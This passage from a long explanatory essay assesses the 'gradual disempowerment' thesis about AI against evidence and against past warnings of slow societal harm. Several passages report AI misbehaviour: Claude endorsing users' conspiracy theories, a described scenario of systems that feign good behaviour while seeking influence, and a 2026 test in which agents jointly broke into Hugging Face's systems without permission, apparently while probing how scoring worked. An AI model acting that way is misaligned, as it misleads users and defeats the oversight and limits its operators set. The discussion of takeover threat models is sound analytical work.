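| Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions had actually been distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgments had actually been distorted | None detected |

The signs included users who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and users who regretted sending messages it had written. Since most people who regret taking advice don't go back and tell the chatbot, the last three figures are probably too low. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on society and culture. In software development, which made up around 40% of use, the share was below 1%.

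The ratings are less exact than these percentages suggest. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" count as a match. The sample also covers only one product in one week.

A bigger limitation is that the study has no comparison group. Someone who believes that his relatives are spying on him might have found agreement on a web forum if he hadn't asked Claude, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in a crisis. Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common in conversations that users sent in as feedback, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed too, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

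Even if Claude caused every case, the study wouldn't show that people were losing influence over institutions, because its definition deliberately leaves out how much power a person has. The study gives the example of a prisoner, who can be empowered within her situation if she sees it accurately and acts on her values. By that standard, people who had lost their jobs and their votes could still count as fully empowered, while a deluded billionaire would not. The study describes the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what it measured.

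One of their illustrations does connect the two. A resident cares about a forest that developers want to clear, but she is short of time, so she asks an AI system to write her comment to the authorities, and the comment doesn't reflect her views. If that happened to thousands of residents, and their comments leaned in the same direction, officials would be responding to views that came from the AI system while believing that they had consulted the public. The study did not compare what people sent with what they believed, or check whether the decision changed as a result, and researchers would have to do both to find out whether this is happening.

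### From jobs to loss of control

The labour market can lead to gradual disempowerment only if AI replaces workers, the replaced workers lose bargaining power, governments and firms stop responding to them, and people can't reverse this. The payroll study provides evidence about the start of the first step. Employers who are hiring fewer beginners still depend on human labour. Employment in the study's whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and their base pay didn't fall noticeably relative to other workers' pay.

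None of the young-worker studies measures effects on politics, and each further step from employment to politics adds its own attribution problem. If AI caused half of a fall in young people's employment, and that fall caused a tenth of a decline in how well the government responded to them, AI would have caused a twentieth of the decline by this route. AI could also affect politics in other ways, such as through surveillance or propaganda, but researchers would have to estimate those effects separately.

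Remote work could also lead to the same outcome by reducing junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler warn that hiring fewer juniors now means fewer experienced workers later. A firm short of experienced people in 2040 would have more reason to rely on AI, whatever caused the shortage. So a finding that AI didn't cause the fall in junior hiring would not be entirely reassuring, and it would be weak evidence about the effects of future systems that could do far more than the chatbots of 2023.

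Defenders can reply that waiting for clear attribution means acting too late, because by the time the evidence arrives, people may have lost the influence they need to respond. This is a good argument for acting under uncertainty, as governments did in 1987 when they agreed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still investigating what had opened the ozone hole. They tightened the treaty as the evidence improved. But they could rely on laboratory chemistry, and nobody has measured anything comparable for the links between jobs, politics and permanent loss of control.

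The argument also doesn't make the thesis more likely to be true. If the risk is grave and the remedy takes few resources, even a 5% chance that the thesis is true may be enough to justify acting.

Attribution still matters because different causes call for different remedies. Lambert and Schindler think that if AI is displacing beginners, governments may need drastic measures such as wage subsidies or changes to the tax system, but if remote work is to blame, firms may mainly need to get better at supervising and training people from a distance. If firms had stopped hiring young people because nobody was in the office to teach them, a tax on AI would do little to help. Paying employers to train beginners could help in either case, so governments could try it before economists agree on the cause.

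## How earlier theories of slow societal harm were tested

Long before AI, people blamed new developments for slow damage to society, and researchers have since checked some of those claims against data. Four have a long record: that economic growth would end in collapse, that machines would take most people's jobs, that personalised feeds would trap people among others who agree with them, and that social media was making teenagers depressed. In each case, defenders and critics ended up disagreeing about what the claim had predicted.

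### A computer model of collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented World3, a computer model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. The model linked population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution. Meadows and colleagues concluded that if current trends continued, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, and that population and industrial capacity would then probably fall suddenly and uncontrollably.

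A deadline of 2072 is too distant to be much use for testing the claim, but the model also included a mechanism. In its "standard run", which continued the trends of 1900 to 1970, industry at first spends 5% of its capital on extracting resources. Once half the resources are gone, extraction becomes harder, and when 30% are left, it takes up half of industry's capital. Too little capital remains to replace worn-out factories, so industrial output per person falls. Food, health services and finally population then fall too.

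Turner (2008) compared three of the model's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted well and the two more hopeful ones did not. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the comparison and projected that industrial output per person would begin a sharp decline in about 2015, the death rate would rise from about 2020, and the population would shrink by half a billion people a decade from about 2030. The economist Quiggin (2014) noted in *Is global collapse imminent?* that 2015 was less than four months away when he wrote.

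Output per person kept growing. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*, manufacturing value added per person rose by 18.1% between 2015 and 2025, after inflation. That figure excludes mining and energy, but a collapse that starts in industry should still have shown up in it. The death rate did rise in 2020, for the first time since 1964, but the COVID-19 pandemic caused the rise, and the rate had fallen back by 2023.

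Turner had compared the standard run only with other scenarios from the same model, and not with a simple rival in which growth continued. The two make nearly the same prediction until 2015, so the close fit to forty years of data was hardly evidence for the collapse. Herrington's comparison in *Update to limits to growth* (2021) had a similar problem. She compared ten variables with four scenarios from a later version of World3, which ended in collapse from resource depletion (the standard run), collapse from pollution, moderate decline despite rapid technological progress, and a stable world. Counting ties, the technology scenario was closest for seven variables, the pollution scenario for six, the standard run for four and the stable world for three. But the scenarios barely diverge before 2020, as she points out. Her test also accepted errors of up to 20%, so the standard run passed on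 food per person despite putting it about 15% too low.

Defenders of the model have mostly revised it. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, searched for better values of 35 parameters, which reduced the overall error by 18%. The largest change raised the average lifetime of industrial capital from 2 years to 15. The recalibrated model still collapses, now between 2024 and 2030, but they warn that nobody should rely on the timing. Pelican Web, which defends the original study, calls the earlier dates "a little too early" and considers readjusting them legitimate. The expected cause of collapse had already changed once. By about 1990 fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and Jørgen Randers, one of the book's co-authors, proposed that pollution would end growth, rather than resource depletion. In Nebel and colleagues' version,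 resource depletion is the cause again.

Critics of *The Limits to Growth* also tested its claim badly. For decades many of them repeated that the book had predicted exhausted resources by 1990 or collapse by 2000, although every downturn in its graphs comes after 2000. Defenders were right to complain about this. They also say, as Meadows and her colleagues always said, that the scenarios were never predictions, but if no scenario is a prediction, no observation can count against one.

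The economist Robert Solow made a better criticism in 1973. He argued that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. This is negative feedback, which Jedlička thinks the gradual AI scenarios neglect. The preprint *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) goes further, arguing that the choice of scenarios makes every path that relies on growth, capitalist or socialist, end in collapse. If so, the design produced the result, much as it did in Sahoo's equation for human decision-making capacity.

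### The 47% estimate

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", meaning that people would find ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He expected this to be temporary, and predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people might work fifteen hours a week. Living standards have risen about as much as he predicted, but people still work far more than fifteen hours. The fear of permanent job losses came back in the 1960s, when President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation. It concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general.

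Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47% of American employment was at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of AI researchers first judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, choosing those they felt most confident about. They then trained an algorithm to reproduce these judgments from nine measures of the skills each occupation requires, and applied it to 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that the algorithm gave at least a 70% chance of being automatable. According to slides from the research project Technequality, the estimate is therefore based entirely on expert judgment, not on records of jobs lost to machines.

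Employment has not fallen by anything like 47%. ITIF (2022), an industry-friendly think tank, counted 16 million more American jobs than in 2013 and an unemployment rate of 3.7%. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) found that employment grew by 12% on average across occupations between 2012 and 2019, and grew even in some of the riskier ones. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% chance of being automatable, and American telemarketing jobs fell by more than half in the following decade. But they also gave accountants 94% and long-distance truck drivers 79%, and there were more of both in 2023 than in 2013. A 2022 study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compared recent growth in occupations that commentators often call doomed with their growth from 1999 to 2009, and found no general acceleration in job losses.

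The ranking of occupations by risk was more accurate than the headline number. In the OECD data, employment grew by about 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones, and American occupations with high risk scores also did worse than low-risk ones between 2019 and 2024. This is a modest success, because economists already knew that routine jobs were declining. *Behind the headline number* tested the scores against American employment from 2013 to 2018 and concluded that they added nothing useful to the older method of classifying jobs by how routine they are.

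Frey and Osborne's paper estimated which jobs computers could do, and explicitly did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, so employment figures can't refute it. Testing that estimate would mean checking, for example, whether a machine could do a whole accountant's job, which is a harder and less newsworthy question. Osborne later co-wrote a study that came closer to a forecast of jobs, putting about 20% of workers in occupations likely to shrink by 2030.

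Frey and Osborne's original window runs until about 2033. Generative AI has also weakened some of the barriers to automation that they relied on, such as machines' lack of creativity. According to Wikipedia's *Carl Benedikt Frey*, they have since concluded that it widens the scope for automation but mainly lets more people do knowledge work with less training. The current evidence on young workers is about generative AI, so it can't show whether their 2013 ranking was right.

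### Filter bubbles

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised search results and news feeds would increasingly show people only what they already agreed with. Others later blamed such feeds for the growing hostility between Republicans and Democrats. That explanation requires both that algorithms show people more like-minded content than they would otherwise see and that this content makes them more hostile.

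Researchers tested both during the 2020 American election. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the political scientist Andy Guess and 16 other academics worked with researchers from Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. They randomly assigned consenting users to keep their normal feed or to receive a different one from 24 September to 23 December:

- **Chronological order:** users saw the newest posts first, with no ranking by an algorithm. The sample was more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.
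- **No reshares:** about 23,000 Facebook users stopped seeing posts that other people had passed on.
- **Less agreement:** about 23,000 Facebook users saw roughly a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics.

Surveys then asked people to rate how warmly they felt towards each party from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the answers into an index of hostility. Cunningham (2023) reports that each of the three treatments changed this index by less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. If people's scores typically differ from the average by 25 points, 0.03 standard deviations is less than one point.

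The claim about exposure also did badly. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* points out that users with the normal ranked feed saw *less* political content from like-minded sources than users with the chronological one. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* notes that some conservative users were in a bubble, but expresses doubt that the algorithm put them there.

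Cunningham doesn't think this settles the matter. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, which summarises his research, argues that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to polarization, because hostility across the country had grown by 1.1 standard deviations. On average, participants answered the surveys after about six weeks of treatment. If social media added 0.03 standard deviations every six weeks, about the limit of what the experiments could detect, it would produce the whole national increase in under five years. Nobody knows whether effects build up like this, but the experiments can't rule it out.

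But Cunningham has other reasons to doubt the theory, and there is also independent evidence against it. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the internet.

In 2024, a group led by Chhandak Bagchi raised another objection, showing that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less of this news than usual, so the result may not apply to ordinary years.

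A later experiment suggests that Pariser's successors should have studied hostile posts rather than agreeable ones. In 2024, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days, moving posts that expressed contempt for the other party up or down. This shifted users' feelings about the other party by about two points out of 100. The effect is small, and nobody knows how long it lasts.

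### Teenagers and social media

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a more specific claim in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argued that smartphones and social media replaced play and face-to-face friendship between about 2010 and 2015, and that this caused the sharp rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers. He expects girls to suffer most. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* lists the mechanisms as social comparison, perfectionism and the spread of emotions between friends.

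Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tested the broader idea in 2019, using surveys of more than 350,000 British and American teenagers. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, so the two ran all the plausible analyses they could instead of choosing one. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Haidt and his colleagues replied that these analyses combined television with social media and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, they found a correlation of about 0.2, which when squared gives about 4% of the variation, ten times Orben and Przybylski's figure.

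Neither figure shows what caused what. The psychologist Odgers (2024) wrote in *The great rewiring*, her review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, that the book's central suggestion is "not supported by science". Her earlier review of 40 studies had found no causal effect. She thinks that when researchers find a link over time, it is because teenagers who are already struggling use social media more. Haidt denied mistaking correlation for causation.

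After Babel, a newsletter that Haidt helps to run, presents the two positions as rival predictions. Heavy use should precede depression if Haidt is right and follow it if Odgers is right. The results so far are mixed. Orben and colleagues followed about 17,000 young people in Britain and reported in 2022 that more social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later, at around ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Lower satisfaction also predicted more use. An American study of nearly 12,000 children, published in 2025, found that increases in use preceded depressive symptoms but not the reverse.

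Trials have found small effects or none, and most have studied adults. In the largest, economists working with Meta paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. Haidt's main answer to these weak results is that the harm works through groups. A girl who quits alone may feel worse because her friends are still online, but if her whole class quit together, they might go back to meeting in person.

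Defenders could use this as an excuse to dismiss every trial that treats individuals. But it also predicts that removing social media from whole groups will help more than removing it from individuals, which researchers can test. Orben is helping to lead a trial in Bradford, England, that assigns entire school year groups to limits on social media. Australia banned accounts for under-16s in December 2025, so researchers can compare a whole country with others, although attributing any change to the ban will be difficult.

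### Revising a claim after a bad result

Critics could make progress when a claim came with a quantity, a date and a mechanism. *The Limits to Growth* gave a mechanism, but its hundred-year deadline was too distant to check, and some critics made up an earlier one. Turner's date was easy to check. Frey and Osborne gave a number and a rough date, but readers took the number as a forecast of lost jobs. Pariser gave a mechanism but no quantity, so nobody had agreed how small an effect would mean his claim had failed.

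Bad results seldom ended the argument, because defenders could move the date, change the cause, or say that the claim had been about something less specific. Scientists revise good theories too, so revision isn't a fault in itself. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed in 1970 that a revision improves a theory if it predicts something new, and that a theory is degenerating if its revisions only explain away failures. Political scientists improved the theory of the oil curse by this standard when they narrowed it to the claim that oil keeps dictators in power, which could still turn out false. Haidt's move from claims about individuals to claims about groups also meets the standard, provided he accepts what the group trials find. Nebel and colleagues are a mixed case, because a collapse between 2024 and 2030 is close enough to check, but they have already said not to trust the timing.

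World3 is the most direct warning for gradual disempowerment. Ten years of rising pay would fit both Kulveit and colleagues' wage model and the view that workers have nothing to worry about, just as industrial growth before 2015 fitted both World3's collapse scenario and the optimistic view that growth would continue.

These cases don't give a probability that a new claim is true. People remember them because the arguments were famous and long-running. A list of famous alarms also tends to leave out warnings that turned out to be right, because people no longer call those alarms.

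### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Workers who made the additive became psychotic, some died, and others nicknamed it "looney gas". According to the European Environment Agency, many experts at a one-day hearing in 1925 warned about the effects on public health. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz show that scientists, officials and company leaders were already arguing about the danger then, half a century before most public health experts thought the controversy had begun.

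Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's chief scientific spokesman, answered that people should separate conjecture from hard facts about harm. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how this standard led to decades of voluntary self-regulation. Critics of gradual disempowerment ask for something similar. Though it sounds reasonable, the standard failed for lead because almost nobody independent was collecting data. For several decades, the industry and scientists it paid did most of the research, so the lack of proof of harm was weak evidence that lead was safe.

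Kehoe collected evidence but lacked an unexposed group for comparison. He found lead in the bodies of Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and took this as a sign that some lead in the body was natural, but the villagers were eating from lead-glazed pottery. The geochemist Clair Patterson solved the problem in the 1960s by measuring lead in old polar ice, which preserved a record of the air before industry. His measurements showed that levels in modern people were far above natural ones. *The Limits to Growth*, one of the best-known warnings of 1972, includes a graph of lead in the Greenland ice cap and so contained evidence of a slow harm that was real.

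The United States required companies to sell unleaded petrol in 1973, partly because lead ruined the new catalytic converters. The phase-out began in 1976, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*, and the law required companies to finish it by 1996. A federal court had upheld the rules in the *Ethyl Corp.* case, which established that the government could regulate a serious risk before anyone had proved the harm. Needleman, in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, observes that removing lead from petrol took sixty years, compared with two years to introduce it.

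The campaign group EDF (2011), citing government agencies, reports that lead in American air fell by 93% between 1980 and 2009, and that by 2005 blood lead levels were 98% lower than in the earliest national data. An article on Mondaq (2021) cites an estimate that lead exposure had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of about 824 million points, and rightly criticizes the figure as too precise.

Kehoe's critics in 1925 had several advantages over someone worried about gradual disempowerment. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison, laboratories could measure it in blood, and the deaths of factory workers had shown what a large dose did. But AI research could lack independent data, as lead research did. The Facebook experiments needed Meta's cooperation, and the study of disempowerment in chatbot conversations needed Anthropic's.

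The remedies also differed in cost. Acting on a mistaken warning about lead in 1925 would have cost little, because companies could have used an alcohol additive that experts considered equally effective and cleaner. Limiting growth because of a mistaken warning could have cost a great deal. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the Yale economist Henry Wallich as saying that limiting growth too soon would mean "consigning billions to permanent poverty".

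## Whether the turn to gradual disempowerment moved the goalposts

Some defenders of the World3 model moved the date of the collapse it projected when the old date passed. Critics similarly accuse people who worry about AI of replacing one catastrophe, a sudden machine takeover, with another that is harder to refute, a slow loss of human influence.

No prominent critic seems to have published exactly this charge, which circulates mostly as an informal complaint. People who make it online tend to ask why anyone needed new arguments for AI risk if the old ones were sound. The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing sceptic about sudden takeover, came close in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), where he wrote that "AI doomers entertain many different fears", so that answering them means discussing many scenarios. But having many fears at once is different from replacing one with another,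 and publication dates can help to show which happened.

### The order of publication

The idea of a gradual catastrophe is older than the charge of moving the goalposts implies. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed among existential risks a "whimper", in which evolutionary development gradually erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Kulveit and colleagues cite this as a forerunner of their thesis. Bostrom published it twelve years before *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to popularise the sudden version.

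Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structural risk in February 2019 but did not claim that it could end civilisation. A month later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a forum post, *What failure looks like*, that AI could cause a disaster on that scale. He thought the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong, and he described two other ways AI could lead to disaster.

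In the scenario Christiano called going out with a whimper, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, while progress on goals that are hard to measure lags behind. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade you than to help you work out what is true. Companies and governments pursue the measurable goals, which drift away from what people wanted, and human reasoning gradually loses its power to correct the drift.

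In the other, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well while good behaviour is useful to them. Then a war or some other shock sets off a chain of failures among automated systems, and people can't regain control. He called this going out with a bang. So he was already describing both a slow failure and a sudden one in 2019.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, supplied the part about competition in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He was interested in processes that no single agent drives and that would turn out much the same if any of the participants were replaced. In his main example, a "production web", companies automate their management to become faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster too. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need. They then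 have no commercial reason to look after people, and their activities become harmful. The example contains most of the economic argument that Kulveit and colleagues made four years later, including the idea that the economy serves people because it depends on them.

Krueger, a co-author of the 2025 paper, was also working on the subject in 2020. That year he and Critch published a survey of research on existential safety, in which they urged researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting.

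*Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025, before the two best-known recent accounts of sudden takeover. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, followed in April, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper that treats superintelligent takeover as speculation inflated by a financial bubble, names both works as part of a "dramatic resurgence" of existential-risk claims that year. This suggests that believers in existential risk were not in retreat.

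### The shift around 2019

The charge of moving the goalposts fits an earlier period better. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, published in May 2019, Adamczewski compared *Superintelligence* with the arguments that had become prominent since. On his reading, the book relied on a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Without the jump, it is harder to argue that a single system could overpower everyone else, or that engineers would have no chance to learn from their mistakes. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace no longer assumed a jump but still worried about misalignment. Others had turned to risks that didn't depend on misalignment, such as war between great powers or competition that wears away human values. Adamczewski noticed that the newer arguments tended to be less detailed, and asked people to say which ones motivated them.

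Some of the criticism of the original argument for AI risk came from inside the field. In a 2020 online question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling but still regarded AI safety and governance as high priorities. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed the holes she saw in the standard argument about superhuman systems with goals of their own.

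A critic could fairly say that a community kept its conclusion while its reasons changed, and that for a while the new reasons were sketchier than the old ones. But that shift happened about six years before gradual disempowerment got its name.

### Whether anyone gave up the takeover claim

Kulveit and colleagues call their thesis an "alternative scenario" and don't argue that sudden takeover is unlikely. They conclude that humanity's future may depend both on preventing AI systems from pursuing hostile goals and on keeping society guided by human values.

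Duvenaud was more explicit in Wiblin's interview, recorded in August 2025. He had led a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, and he said he was "still very worried" about a sudden loss of control. He thinks the most likely future is one where society gets some way into gradual disempowerment, and then either alignment fails or there is a much faster takeover. He thinks research on sudden loss of control is still badly underfunded, and that research on steering a whole civilisation is even more neglected, though much harder to make progress on.

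The leading takeover theorists haven't changed their minds either. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and *The Problem*, an essay that restates the case for takeover, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to AI that far surpasses people. In a September 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he was talking about AI systems going rogue in "a really recognizably violent, horrible event", not about gradual disempowerment.

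Events in 2026 gave them more examples to cite. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anthropic's models had also broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests.

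Neither incident was an attempt to take over the world. METR thought the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. But they were acting together, without permission, against an outside target, which is much closer to the older worry about takeover than to gradual disempowerment. This makes it less plausible that researchers moved away from the takeover story because it had become embarrassing.

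### A person, a community and a crowd

The charge combines three situations that call for different responses. In one, a person changes their own claim. Garfinkel did this and said so publicly, as people should when an argument stops convincing them. He would have moved the goalposts if he had defended the old argument until it failed and then insisted that he had meant something else all along.

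A community sometimes changes what it emphasises without any member changing their mind. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says on its website that nobody thinks AI will turn us into paperclips, a reference to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal without limit. It then describes a gradual path to extinction "with no single dramatic moment". Readers may reasonably suspect a campaigner of choosing the story that sounds least like a film. But the emphasis isn't new, since the institute's 2023 open letter already warned of minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

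Some critics of the takeover story had asked for a change of emphasis. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found in a September 2024 search. They complained that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, and wanted researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on the structural conditions in which people use AI, such as the power of big technology companies today. *Gradual Disempowerment* would only partly satisfy them, because it warns of permanent catastrophe.

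Sometimes the different arguments come from people who hold different views. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents its arguments separately, each with counterarguments, and nobody has to accept all ten. Hanson rejects sudden takeover but has warned that cultures may drift in ways that do catastrophic harm, and Kulveit and colleagues cite him for it. Because he never believed in sudden takeover, he can't be using the gradual risk to defend it.

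Someone who holds both claims can still cheat, and arithmetic shows how. Suppose a person puts the chance of sudden takeover at 20%, and thinks that if it doesn't happen there is a 6.25% chance of gradual disempowerment. Her total is

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.0625 = 0.25$$

A critic then persuades her that sudden takeover has only a 10% chance. The gradual scenario now has slightly more room, since it can happen in 90% of futures instead of 80%, and her total should fall to

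$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.156$$

If she still says 25%, she has moved the goalposts, unless she has separate evidence that the gradual scenario is about three times as likely as she used to think.

### Lakatos's test

Lakatos's account of when a revision improves a theory is useful here because he judged a series of theories together. He thought scientists work within research programmes. Each has a hard core, which its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive only if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true.

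Lakatos contrasted Newton's physics, which he considered progressive, with Marxism, which he considered degenerating. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 1758, and it did, after both men had died. Marxists had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. When workers got richer, Marxists attributed it to imperialism, and they also explained why the first revolution had happened in Russia instead. Lakatos objected that they always came up with these explanations after the events.

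For AI risk, the hard core could be the belief that advanced AI may permanently take control away from humanity. The assumption that AI would advance in a sudden jump changed around 2019. Christiano had already replaced it in 2018 with a testable prediction of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. His prediction would be false if the world economy went straight from ordinary growth to doubling in a year. Lakatos wanted this kind of revision, although the test may be a long way off.

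Kulveit and colleagues' distinctive prediction is that people will lose control even if their AI systems do as they are told. Nobody has confirmed this, so by Lakatos's standard it is only theoretical progress. But Lakatos didn't think a research programme had to succeed quickly, and he accepted that a degenerating one could recover.

It is doubtful, though, that takeover arguments and gradual disempowerment belong to one research programme. The core claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that societies serve people because they need them. A takeover theorist can reject this claim without weakening the case for takeover, and an economist can accept it without believing that any AI will ever rebel. If the programmes are separate, Kulveit and colleagues were not repairing the takeover argument. Their thesis then has to be supported by its own predictions, and the long history of takeover arguments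 gives it no support.

### When two stories shelter each other

A narrower worry remains, that defenders could avoid objections by switching between arguments. Suppose a critic argues that today's models mostly follow instructions and that engineers will have time to correct mistakes. A defender can answer that humanity could lose control even if every model were obedient. If the critic then argues that obedient models would leave their owners in charge, the defender can answer that the models may not stay obedient. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but if the defender can always use whichever one the critic isn't addressing, no objection will count against the conclusion that humanity is in danger.

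The risk is greater because the stories overlap, as the dispute over misalignment showed. Carlsmith distinguished his violent event from gradual disempowerment, but he also wanted to include cases where many AI systems trade, fight and form coalitions without any shared plan, until "the humans eventually get locked out". He compared this with the way humans came to dominate chimpanzees. An audience member pointed out that humans never rose up against chimpanzees in a single event, and Carlsmith agreed. Without a violent event, his broader scenario is hard to distinguish from gradual disempowerment.

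Combined probabilities make this worse. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By "doom" he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, which includes futures in which competition replaces people with beings he finds morally alien, but many listeners will probably picture machines killing everyone. He says his figure would be only 5% to 10% if he thought such a competitive future was valuable in itself. Most of his estimate therefore depends on a judgment about which futures are good, and evidence about how AI systems behave can't do much to change that judgment.

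Holding both worries is reasonable, and showing that one is unlikely doesn't refute the other. The way to avoid moving the goalposts is to give each its own probability and date, as Critch did in 2024. He estimated an "additional" 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI after its development and then die out, and put four-fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is very high and may well be wrong, but it can be tested. If people are still in control in 2040, his numbers imply that the chance should fall from 50% to at most 17%, however likely a sudden takeover seems by then.

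## Whether the research draws attention from more concrete risks

A researcher who gives gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover separate probabilities still has to decide which to work on, and two groups of critics object to choosing gradual disempowerment. Some people in AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination, surveillance and other present harms, find it too speculative and say that talk of existential catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Some AI safety researchers think it is too slow to be urgent, so structural work can wait and the people doing it could be working on misalignment or misuse.

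### Extinction headlines and present harms

The ethics critics' complaint became common in 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article also argues that neither the existential framing nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the dangers to poorer countries well.

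Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction complaint into four alleged effects. Talk of existential risk is said to attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to regulate systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think the release of ChatGPT explains the investment better. On regulation, they point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

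The paper concludes that the complaint is largely unsupported, although it allows that some distraction is possible. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper takes existential risk to mean extinction, so its defence doesn't automatically apply to a slow loss of human influence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and their opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were,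 and how much they would matter.

The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (3,000 Americans and Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
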